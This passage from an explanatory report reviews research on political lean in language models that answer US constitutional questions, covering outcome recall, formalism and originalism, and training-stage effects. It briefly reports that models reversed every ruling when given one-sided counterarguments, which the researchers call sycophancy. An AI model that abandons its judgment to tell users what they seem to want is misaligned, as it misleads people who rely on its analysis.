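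Asking a model who won a case is more useful, provided that the question comes in a separate conversation. A researcher could give only the case's name, much as Demir did when asking for holdings, and then measure lean separately for the cases the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. This sorting will be imperfect because, with two possible winners, a model that remembers nothing is right about half the time, and a model that cannot state an outcome may still lean towards it. The cases a model gets wrong are also likely to be more obscure, and obscure cases may differ politically from famous ones.

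Researchers can test for recall by changing the facts of a case. If a change ought to reverse the result and the model still gives the historical answer, it is probably repeating the outcome rather than deciding the case. Posner and Saran (2025) used a related design in *Judge AI*. They simulated a war-crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. In contested constitutional cases, it is hard to know which changes ought to matter, since judges often disagree about exactly that, so lawyers from both sides would have to approve the alterations.

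A wholly invented case has no outcome for a model to remember, and researchers can write as many as a test needs, including matched pairs that swap the parties' politics. But the researchers choose the facts and may slant them without noticing. A case that closely resembles a real one can also lead the model to recall the real ruling.

The soundest test uses cases decided after a model's training, but these are also the scarcest. LePhilBench's 489 cases average about 25 a year. With 25 cases, a measured share near one-half has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect most leans. Comparing several models leaves even fewer cases because, as Li and colleagues point out, each case must postdate every model's training.

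A European experiment faced the same shortage. In early trials for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found that models had memorised cases of the European Court of Human Rights, especially much-discussed ones. They therefore collected 30 recent free-expression cases, but some still predated the training cutoff of the model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the 22 cases they evaluated, always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time, and the model's best result was only one case better. The facts also came from the court's judgments, so they could hint at the result even in a new case. A Supreme Court test could avoid this by using summaries written before the ruling.

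Researchers can also test for recall by comparing models with different training dates. Li and colleagues used questions that closed in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek's forecasts had a squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better), but the two did about equally well on events after both models' training data ended. The same design would work for Supreme Court cases. If a newer model sides with the majority much more often than an older one on cases decided between their two training dates, and the difference disappears on later cases, recall is the likely reason.

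## Do models favour a particular way of reading a constitution?

A model that isn't recalling an outcome needs a method for getting from a constitution to an answer, and a preference for one method could favour one political side. The evidence so far suggests that leading models tend to apply whatever rule is currently in force and have no firm attachment to originalism or living constitutionalism. Which side this tendency helps depends on the rules, and a sentence in the prompt can override it.

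### Two cases under four instructions

Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025) reports the most direct test, a small one in which they put two questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in 2024. The first, from *Dobbs*, was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability are unconstitutional. The second was whether the Supreme Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that had allowed universities to consider an applicant's race. It came from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at most American universities.

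The prompt told the model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for a three-page opinion based on the law as of 1 June 2022, before either ruling. Coan and Surden used four versions:

- The first named no method.
- The second asked for liberal living constitutionalism in the style of William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, two prominent liberal justices of the twentieth century.
- The third asked for "original-public-meaning originalism" and said nothing more about it.
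- The fourth described the same method at length, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Solum. It said that original meaning settles a question only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised that meaning. Otherwise, a judge may consider precedent, prudence and moral reasoning.

Both models gave the same answers:

| Instruction | Abortion bans before viability | Affirmative action |
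|---|---|---|
| No method | Unconstitutional | Keep Grutter |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Unconstitutional | Keep Grutter |
| Originalism, short description | Not always unconstitutional | Overrule Grutter |
| Originalism, long description | Unconstitutional | Overrule Grutter |

The article contradicts itself about the last answer. Its table shows both models overruling Grutter under the long description, but its text says that they followed precedent on both questions. The table and text agree that the models abandoned Roe under the short description of originalism and kept it under the long one. Originalists also disagree about how much history settles, so whoever writes the prompt has to choose a version of the method, and that choice can determine how the model rules.

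The affirmative action result suggests that the models may not have been working from history. According to Coan and Surden, there is a fairly strong consensus among academics that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models ruled against it when told to be originalists. They suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism from their training data and answered accordingly. The models may instead have drawn on real originalist arguments against affirmative action, such as the one in Clarence Thomas's concurring opinion in the Harvard case.

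Coan and Surden then gave both models standard counterarguments to each answer, and the models reversed themselves every time. Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The prompt they quote makes this hard to judge, because a model could easily take it as an instruction to change sides. It lists about ten points against a right to abortion and none in favour, then tells the model to "rewrite your decision". A fairer check would also try bad arguments, since a model that gives way to those as readily as to good ones is deferring to the user rather than weighing the arguments.

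Coan and Surden call their simulation an illustration and warn against generalising from it. They write that a robust version would supply both parties' briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries. Newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

### Deference to precedent or liberal preference?

When given no method of interpretation, the models upheld both the right to abortion and affirmative action. Coan and Surden attribute this to small-"c" conservatism, by which they mean a system that predicts likely text will tend to follow established law. But a model with a liberal lean would have given the same two answers, because the precedents on both issues were liberal in June 2022.

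The prompt also encouraged the models to follow precedent, because it specified the law as of a certain date. This made the abortion question close to a request to report the law in force at that time. The models' answers are unlikely to come from recall of the actual rulings, since the Court ruled the other way in both cases.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need questions on which the standing precedent is conservative. Several are available:

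| Question | Answer under precedent | Usual liberal answer |
|---|---|---|
| May a state ban abortion before viability? (June 2022, before Dobbs) | No | No |
| The same question today | Yes | No |
| May a city ban handguns in the home? | No (*District of Columbia v. Heller*, 2008) | Yes |
| May Congress limit corporations' independent spending on elections? | No (*Citizens United v. FEC*, 2010) | Yes |

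The easiest test is to change the date in the prompt. A model that follows precedent should answer the abortion question differently for June 2022 and June 2023, whereas a model with a firm liberal preference should not. But the model may only be reporting the law on each date. It would be better to ask the model whether the Court should overrule a precedent, as Coan and Surden did with Grutter, and to include equal numbers of liberal and conservative precedents.

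If a model keeps a share L of the liberal precedents and a share C of the conservative ones, then

support for precedent = (L + C) / 2

political lean = (L − C) / 2

For example, a model that upholds 90% of the liberal precedents and 50% of the conservative ones has 70% support for precedent and a liberal lean of 20 percentage points. A model that always follows precedent has 100% support and no lean, while one that always takes the liberal side has 50% support and a liberal lean of 50 points.

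Coan and Surden's default prompt measures only L, which was 100% on two precedents, and leaves C unknown. The two groups of precedents would also have to be similar in age and in how widely people rely on them, because judges have nonpolitical reasons to keep an older ruling. In June 2022, Roe was 49 years old and Heller was 14. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind.

### Models as formalist judges

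Better evidence that models follow precedent comes from cases with little partisan content. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on whether the lower court had followed precedent, and not on sympathy for the defendant. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had taken part in the experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

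Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeats an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 federal judges, which asks which state's law should apply to an invented car accident. According to a French report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the case is before a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's firm rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard favours the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions.

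The Czech trade magazine Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Evidently, not all language models are formalist. Guessing between the two states would give the right answer half the time, so GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout may simply have failed to apply the doctrine. Likewise, GPT-5's perfect score may reflect legal skill as much as a judicial philosophy.

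The judges' 52% is harder to interpret. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on them in this experiment, so it doesn't explain their departures from the law. Posner and Saran suggest that judges may use the freedom a standard gives them to avoid results that seem unjust. But some of the departures were probably mistakes, since the judges didn't always follow Wyoming's firm rule either.

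In an April 2026 lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law. Judges' opinions justify decisions by rules, even when something else influenced the judge, so a model that learns from them learns only the rules.

However, instructions can make models abandon this formalism. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments with short invented cases. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas the humans balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would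 do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

This may also explain why Posner and Saran couldn't get GPT-4o to act like a judge. Models seem able to replace one instruction with another but seem to have difficulty mixing law and sympathy in the proportions that judges do.

Newer models show some of the same rigidity in criminal cases. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 real cases from a collection covering 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives, one that applied the statute mechanically and ignored the circumstances, and one that argued from the story of the case without proper legal support. The researchers checked which of the three each model's judgment most resembled, comparing only the type of outcome and the sentence.

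GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave answers closest to the court's judgment in 84% to 94% of cases. They missed 53 times in total, and 39 of those answers were closest to the mechanical judgment. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, missed far more often and usually in the other direction. The difference between the two groups is suggestive, but GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases and Gemini's tendency was within the margin of error.

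### Reading a broad phrase

The formalism experiments mostly test whether a model applies a rule whose meaning is fairly clear. Contested constitutional questions are often disputes about what phrases like "due process" and "equal protection" mean. A model can apply clear rules strictly and still read such phrases broadly.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Five open-weight models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. They did so once without guidance, once when told to read the principle narrowly, as a textualist would, and once when told to read it broadly, according to its purpose. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts on a conversation, the researchers checked which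 verdict the model had reached without guidance.

All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but the wording of the principle mattered. Broad readings dominated for a principle about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", which sounds much like a bill of rights, but most models preferred the narrow reading for a principle against toxicity, racism and sexism. Disagreement between the models was at or near its highest when they had no guidance on how to read the principle.

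These were rules for chatbots, and the models were fairly small, so the result may not carry over to constitutional law. If it did, the political effect would be mixed, because a broad reading of "liberty" favours abortion rights and a broad reading of "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms" favours gun owners.

Different models may also start from different assumptions. When Coan and Surden asked whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached opposite conclusions. The Third Amendment bars the government from housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. The models disagreed about whether to take the word "soldier" literally.

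*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* found an even wider gap in private law when it tested whether models would recommend breaking a contract to take a better offer, if the other party would receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in only 3.9% of cases. GPT-5 was also the model that never departed from the law in the car-accident experiment. It apparently follows a clear legal rule when judging a dispute, but takes an economist's view when the law leaves the choice to the person asking. A model's default method in one kind of task therefore does not reliably predict another model's method, or even its own method in a different task.

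### When formalism helps one side

Formalism only requires a judge to apply the rule, so it has no political direction of its own. But it gains one in at least three situations.

A formalist model can appear to lean politically, most obviously when the rules themselves favour one side, as precedent on abortion did both before and after Dobbs. A strictly formalist model would have kept the same method when Dobbs was decided in June 2022, but its score on a test of lean would have moved from liberal to conservative. As the present Court replaces liberal precedents with conservative ones, the same formalism will produce more conservative answers.

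Formalism can also remove a consideration that usually helps one side. Human judges may sometimes rule for criminal defendants out of sympathy, and those rulings count as liberal. If so, a model that ignores sympathy will look more conservative than the judges in those cases. It could look more liberal than them in tax cases, where a ruling for the taxpayer counts as conservative.

The third situation matters most for contested constitutional questions, because judges often disagree about which rule a formalist should follow. In Dobbs, a judge who looked to precedent would have struck down Mississippi's law, while one who looked to the history of the Fourteenth Amendment might have upheld it. Both could claim to be following the law without regard to sympathy or consequences. A model told to "apply the law" would still have to choose between these approaches, and a political preference could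 influence that choice without any visible departure from the rules.

Human judges' methods and votes are connected. Zheng and colleagues built profiles of judges covering matters such as originalism and the weight of precedent, and these profiles helped models predict how dissenting justices would vote. But one of the fourteen questions in each profile was whether the judge's opinions were conservative or liberal, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from method alone.

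Researchers could test whether a model's answers depend on its method of interpretation or its politics by using cases where the two favour different results. Originalism, for example, sometimes helps criminal defendants. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), Antonin Scalia relied on history to strengthen a defendant's right to confront witnesses. A model that follows originalism should reach such results as readily as conservative ones, and a model that misses them may be treating "originalist" as another word for "conservative".

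### Can a model carry out an originalist inquiry?

An originalist is supposed to find out how people used words when they adopted the constitution. One way to do this is corpus linguistics, which uses large, searchable collections of texts from the period. Researchers find every use of a word, sort the uses by meaning and count them.

Simon (2026), in *Statistically Significant Judging*, compared ChatGPT with a study of this kind by the legal scholar Lee Strang. Strang studied what "religion" meant in the First Amendment, which took effect in 1791. Over three years, his team searched two collections of texts from the period, and each member independently sorted the uses of the word. Strang concluded that its conventional meaning was theistic (involving belief in a god).

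Simon asked ChatGPT whether the word's original conventional meaning was theistic, and ChatGPT answered that it was "not strictly theistic". When Simon asked for its sources, it listed suitable writings by James Madison and Thomas Jefferson. But it also relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1947 and 1961, which are not evidence of how people used the word in 1791. It described deism as belief in a creator but counted it as non-theistic. It also attributed Robert Cord's book *Separation of Church and State: Historical Fact and Current Fiction* to the historian Philip Hamburger.

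ChatGPT acknowledged examples on both sides but, when asked how it had chosen between them, said it found the non-theistic ones "more compelling". It gave no counts, so readers could not check its conclusion as they can check Strang's. Its analysis changed when Simon told it to use only sources from around the time of ratification, a limit that an originalist would have applied from the start.

ChatGPT's answer therefore resembled originalist research without following its method. The comparison is harsh, though, because ChatGPT had no collection of texts to search and Simon was comparing a few paragraphs with a three-year project. Strang's result is also open to dispute, because a word's most common use doesn't necessarily set the limits of its meaning. Even if most uses of "religion" in 1791 referred to belief in a god, people might have accepted the word for other beliefs.

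Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same passages that Strang's team read, asking it to sort them, and comparing its labels with the team's, passage by passage. Models already label court rulings fairly accurately, so they might do well at this. If they did, they would be useful assistants to an originalist, but someone would still have to choose the texts and decide what to conclude from the counts.

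Simon's result is also in some tension with Coan and Surden's. ChatGPT gave a broad answer that modern liberals would probably welcome when Simon asked about original meaning without mentioning originalism as a school. Coan and Surden told models to be committed originalists, and the short prompt produced two conservative answers. The questions and model versions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this difference if models were reproducing the conclusions people associate with a phrase.

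### The case against models as interpreters

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit to interpret law for judges. Some judges have already tried them. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case about a trampoline.

Their objection has two parts. The first is a reliability gap, where small changes to a prompt or system can reverse the answer. The second is an epistemic gap, where even a perfectly stable answer might not measure what it is meant to measure. They compare this to surveying breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, which would reveal only what the buyers believe, however large and careful the survey.

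The best reply to doubts about models' reliability is that human interpreters aren't very consistent either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models from different companies gave similar results under varied settings and prompts, and that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. It draws partly on Jonathan Choi's study of the ordinary meaning of words, which asked questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three leading models differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, while the typical person differed by 21 to 23. By that measure, asking a model about ordinary meaning is about as good as asking one member of the public. Newer models may also be more consistent. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, finds that leading models are less sensitive to a prompt's framing than smaller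 ones, although they still give some implausible answers.

This reply is fairly strong for everyday words and much weaker for contested constitutional questions. Coan and Surden's two models agreed on every prompt, yet changing the interpretive method in the prompt reversed the results. Agreement between models doesn't help a judge decide which method to put in the prompt. It also does little to show that the answers are right, because models that learned from similar texts can make the same mistake.

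*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that AI could be more objective than people about what connects past cases, because a model has no motive to reach a particular political outcome. But a model can lean politically without a motive. If it has learned to associate originalism with conservative results, its answers will favour conservatives whenever someone asks for an originalist reading.

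A model's reading of a constitution is also harder to check than its reading of an insurance policy. Researchers can check how a model reads "landscaping" by asking people what they call landscaping, but a survey could not check its reading of "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment in the same way, because the two sides in Dobbs disagreed about whether the evidence should be the understanding in 1868, later precedent or present-day values.

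## Does the lean come from the text models read or from later training?

Coan and Surden suggested that models had learned from their training data to treat originalism as a conservative position. Training includes both pretraining and post-training, and there is evidence that each affects political lean. One study of Supreme Court cases ties models' answers to the text they read in pretraining, while a comparison based on voter surveys finds that most of the lean appears only after post-training. These results are largely compatible, since pretraining text probably influences which issues a model is more liberal on, and post-training probably does more to set how liberal it is overall. Neither study establishes that the two stages have these separate effects on constitutional questions.

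### Matching answers to training text

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with five large text collections. It used 32 Supreme Court cases that the political scientists Stephen Jessee, Neil Malhotra and Maya Sen had turned into survey questions for the American public. One question asks whether states can ban in-person religious gatherings because of COVID-19. The Court had ruled that they cannot, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed.

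Each model answered every question 30 times, five times under each of six prompts, and Xu and colleagues recorded how often it supported the Court's ruling. They then estimated how far each text collection supported the same rulings:

1. They searched the collection using the names of the parties and a few keywords, such as "lethal injection" and "capital punishment" for a case about methods of execution.
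2. They kept documents of fewer than about 4,000 words. In Dolma, the collection behind the OLMo models, this left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case.
3. Llama-3-70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly supportive) and set aside unrelated ones.
4. They averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average into a probability of support.

Every model, text collection and group of voters had 32 numbers, one per case, and Xu and colleagues calculated the correlations between these sets. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Two OLMo models, the only ones known to have trained on exactly the text in the study, had correlations with Dolma of 0.63 and 0.57. Squaring the higher correlation shows that support in the text accounts for about 40% of the variation in that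 model's answers. This estimate is rough because there are only 32 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.63 correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

Llama-3-70B's answers had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its training text, and 0.48 with the views of Democratic respondents. It would be easy to conclude that the model is closer to its text than to Democrats. The Williams test checks whether such a gap could be chance. An ordinary test would treat the two correlations as coming from separate samples, but both use the same Llama answers to the same questions. The Williams test allows for this overlap by including the correlation between the text and the Democrats. If 1 stands for the model, 2 for the text and 3 for the Democrats, and n is the number of cases, then

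t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²(1 − r₂₃)³ ) ]

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

The paper prints r₁₂ in place of the first r₂₃, apparently by mistake. If the text and the Democrats had a correlation of 0.3, an invented figure, t would be about 0.28, far below the 2.05 needed for significance. With 32 cases, the difference would be significant only if the model's correlation with Democrats dropped from 0.48 to about 0.14. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference for Llama, but they found that both OLMo models and GPT-4o were significantly closer to three of the text collections than to the groups of voters.

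OpenAI has not disclosed what text it trained GPT-4o on, so if that model's answers also match Dolma, a match doesn't show that a model got its views from that particular collection. The three collections also closely resemble one another. It is safer to conclude that most of these models' answers resemble English-language web text in general.

The method may also exaggerate the match. Llama-3-70B rated the documents and was one of the eight models tested. If its ratings of ambiguous documents leaned the same way as its answers, the text would appear to match its answers and those of similar models. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this bias. The models are now old, and several of the cases were decided under statutes rather than the Constitution, including *Bostock v. Clayton County*, on firing employees for being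 gay.

The most important limitation is that all eight models had gone through post-training. Xu and colleagues also looked for a correlation with OLMo's post-training data and found none, but one of the two datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the other for only 10. Their design therefore can't show at which stage of training the models acquired their views.

### Before and after post-training

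Aldahoul and colleagues addressed this question by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with the tuned versions that companies make from them. They asked three pairs of models questions from the 2022 and 2024 surveys of American voters. Each model answered every question ten times, five with the options in one order and five in the other. The researchers used each model's most common answer to each question to place it on the voters' left-right scale. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

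All three base models were near the centre except Llama on the 2022 survey, where it was already between weak and strong Democrats. Every tuned version was further left:

| Model family | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Qwen's shift in 2022 is almost half the distance between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Faulborn and colleagues that similarly found base models fairly neutral and tuned models more left-leaning.

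A base model near the centre may not be neutral, however, because base models continue text and often handle questions badly. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model chose whichever option came first. The other three gave mostly the same answers in both orders, which rules out that habit but not a habit of supporting whatever the question proposes. A model with that second habit could look centrist on a survey with proposals from both sides, just as a model that habitually votes No could look partisan in the Swiss experiment. The base models' answers were mixed, and post-training made them more consistent as well as more liberal. Some of the shift could therefore be a lean that the base model had already learned but couldn't show in its answers.

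Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used a better safeguard against this problem. They gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably. They kept only the scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer. Six of the seven base models were still close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no significant preference about China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that their questions didn't reveal. Because they studied international disputes, their experiment shows that post-training can create a strong political preference but doesn't show that it creates a liberal one.

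Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured models' perplexity on material from political parties in 37 languages rather than asking the models questions. Perplexity is how unexpected a text is to a model. It was higher for texts by far-right and nationalist parties than for texts by social democrats, and the results for base and tuned versions were highly correlated. Lerner and Yvon infer that the difference comes from pretraining. This is good evidence about which political language a model has learned, but weaker evidence about how it would decide a case, because a model can learn one side's arguments and still decide for the other.

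### Pattern and level

The two main findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation and an average position measure different things. Here is an invented model's share of liberal answers before and after post-training:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 60% | 80% |
| Gun control | 45% | 65% |
| Campaign spending | 30% | 50% |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, even though the model has become 20 points more liberal on every question. If the first column matched the pretraining text, the second would match it equally well. Pretraining would then explain why the model is more liberal on some issues than on others, while post-training would explain the overall 20-point shift.

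Xu and colleagues' figures don't fully separate pattern from level. They measured support for the Court, whose rulings were liberal in only about a third of the cases. A general move to the left would change the correlation, because it would raise a model's support for those rulings and lower it for the rest.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the combined explanation. The study compared models' positions on eight policy issues with those in their training text, and followed one model, OLMo 3, through its training stages. The base model's positions already correlated at 0.92 with its main pretraining text. After the first stage of post-training, the model's positions correlated at 0.96 with that stage's data. The direction of the positions stayed the same throughout, but they were weaker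 in the base model.

The data at the two stages differed in much the same way, with a stronger left lean in post-training. In OLMo 3's main pretraining text, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1. In the first post-training dataset the ratio was 6.3 to 1, although a smaller share of that dataset was political.

But eight issues is a small sample. The positions in all the pretraining collections Ceron and colleagues examined were also similar, so a model would match almost any of them. The policy statements came from European voting guides. Legal text may also lean differently from political text in general, since gun laws and legal issues around abortion were among the topics that stood out in the right-leaning documents.

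### How post-training could move a model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation follows, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion through both stages, and found that the example answers had the most influence on those positions. One small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points when it learned from real chatbot conversations. When it learned from artificial examples, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Both datasets exist to teach models to follow instructions, so training can introduce a lean that nobody intended.

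Preference optimisation with standard data changed models' positions less, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually took the same political side. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal. The abortion results fit that description, since no figure moved by more than 13 points, but one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some methods changed models' positions substantially.

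Controlled training experiments give the clearest evidence of what causes the lean. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%. When the models answered directly, their answers were more lopsided than the training data, and the preference carried over, more weakly, to questions not covered in training. Post-training data rarely mentions court cases, but a model could still learn a liberal lean from ordinary political questions and apply it to the Fourteenth Amendment.

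Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pass its preference to another model trained on its answers, even when those answers contain no explicit opinion questions. This might help explain why models from American, Chinese and Emirati developers all moved left in Aldahoul and colleagues' test, if the developers trained them partly on output from similar chatbots.

The base model may still affect the result. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models to fact-check posts by self-described proud Democrats or proud Republicans. Post-training made two models with the same base more suspicious of the Republicans relative to the Democrats. A third model, with a different base but much of the same post-training data as one of those two, moved the other way. This is only weak evidence, because the changes were at most about 2.5 percentage points, and two of the three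 were smaller than the largest change caused by an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour.

There is very little evidence from legal questions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that post-training brought models' legal interpretations slightly closer to ordinary speakers' judgements, but it did not test for a political lean.

### An experiment on constitutional questions

A decisive experiment would combine different base models with different post-training recipes and then ask all of them to decide constitutional questions. It could work like this:

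1. Lawyers from both sides approve several hundred questions. "Yes" is the liberal answer to half of them, and those about overruling a precedent include as many conservative precedents as liberal ones.
2. Researchers put two base models through the same two post-training recipes. They also use a third recipe that teaches the models how to answer questions but contains no politics or law.
3. At every stage they check that the model can answer at all, using undisputed questions such as the minimum age of a senator. They also reverse the order of the options and the wording of the questions.
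4. They code all answers by liberal direction and report the overall level separately from the pattern across questions.

The possible results would point to different sources:

| Result | Likely source of the lean |
|---|---|
| Models with the same base lean alike, whatever the recipe | Pretraining |
| Models with the same recipe lean alike, whatever the base | Post-training |
| The recipe without politics or law produces the full lean | Pretraining, which the base model could not express |

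Under the assumptions used above for Llama, a test with 300 questions could detect a gap of about 0.11 between two correlations, whereas a test with 32 questions could detect only a gap of about 0.39 or more.

Researchers could then measure the size of each effect by varying the share of liberal answers in the post-training data, as Liu and colleagues did, and by separately continuing a base model's pretraining on liberal or conservative legal commentary. If they also measured support for precedent, they could tell whether post-training makes models more liberal or only more willing to follow existing law.

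Researchers could test part of this without training new models, by putting the constitutional questions to Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the openly documented Tülu 3 70B, OLMo 2 32B, and their base models. The tuned Llama and Tülu share a base model, and OLMo shares post-training data with Tülu.

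## In which direction do models err when they predict justices' votes?

If a model's wrong forecasts of justices' votes were mostly too liberal or mostly too conservative, they might reveal a lean in the model itself.

The clearest pattern, however, is that models predict party-line splits among the justices more often than they occur. Because the Court has six Republican appointees and three Democratic ones, this mistake can produce more conservative errors than liberal ones even if the model has no political lean. No published study appears to show a consistent liberal or conservative error after accounting for this.

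### Votes, winners and direction

Vote accuracy is the share of individual justices' votes that a forecaster gets right. Case accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecaster picks the right winner. Getting one vote wrong in a 5–4 case can mean picking the wrong winner, but in a 9–0 case a forecaster can get four votes wrong and still pick the winner.

Accuracy on votes and accuracy on case outcomes can diverge, as a contest over the Court's 2002 term shows. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts how Theodore Ruger and colleagues matched a simple algorithm against 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as the court it came from and the kinds of parties involved. Both sides got about two-thirds of the votes right, but the algorithm picked the winner in 75% of cases and the experts in 59%.

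Neither measure shows directional error. For that, a researcher has to label each vote liberal or conservative and count the wrong forecasts on each side. If C is the number of forecasts that were too conservative, L the number that were too liberal and N the number of all forecasts, then

net directional error = (C − L) / N

Net error equals the share of conservative votes in the forecasts minus the share in the real decisions, so a positive value means that the errors were conservative on balance. Suppose a model forecasts 100 votes and gets 20 wrong, 15 of them too conservative and 5 too liberal. Its vote accuracy is 80% and its net error is 10 percentage points in the conservative direction. Another model with the same accuracy could have a net error of zero.

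### What a forecast has to beat

A forecaster who knows nothing about a case can still do well by always picking the petitioner, the party that asked the Court to hear it. Petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time, according to *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026). The justices choose their cases, and they have more to gain from correcting a ruling they think is wrong than from approving one they think is right. In the term that began in October 2024, always predicting reversal would have been right in 73% of cases and on 65% of votes.

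Another simple rule is to predict that all six Republican appointees will vote conservative and all three Democratic appointees will vote liberal. This rule gets every vote right in a party-line split. In a unanimous case, it gets six votes right if the decision is conservative and three if it is liberal. A model that follows this rule will predict many votes correctly without analysing the case.

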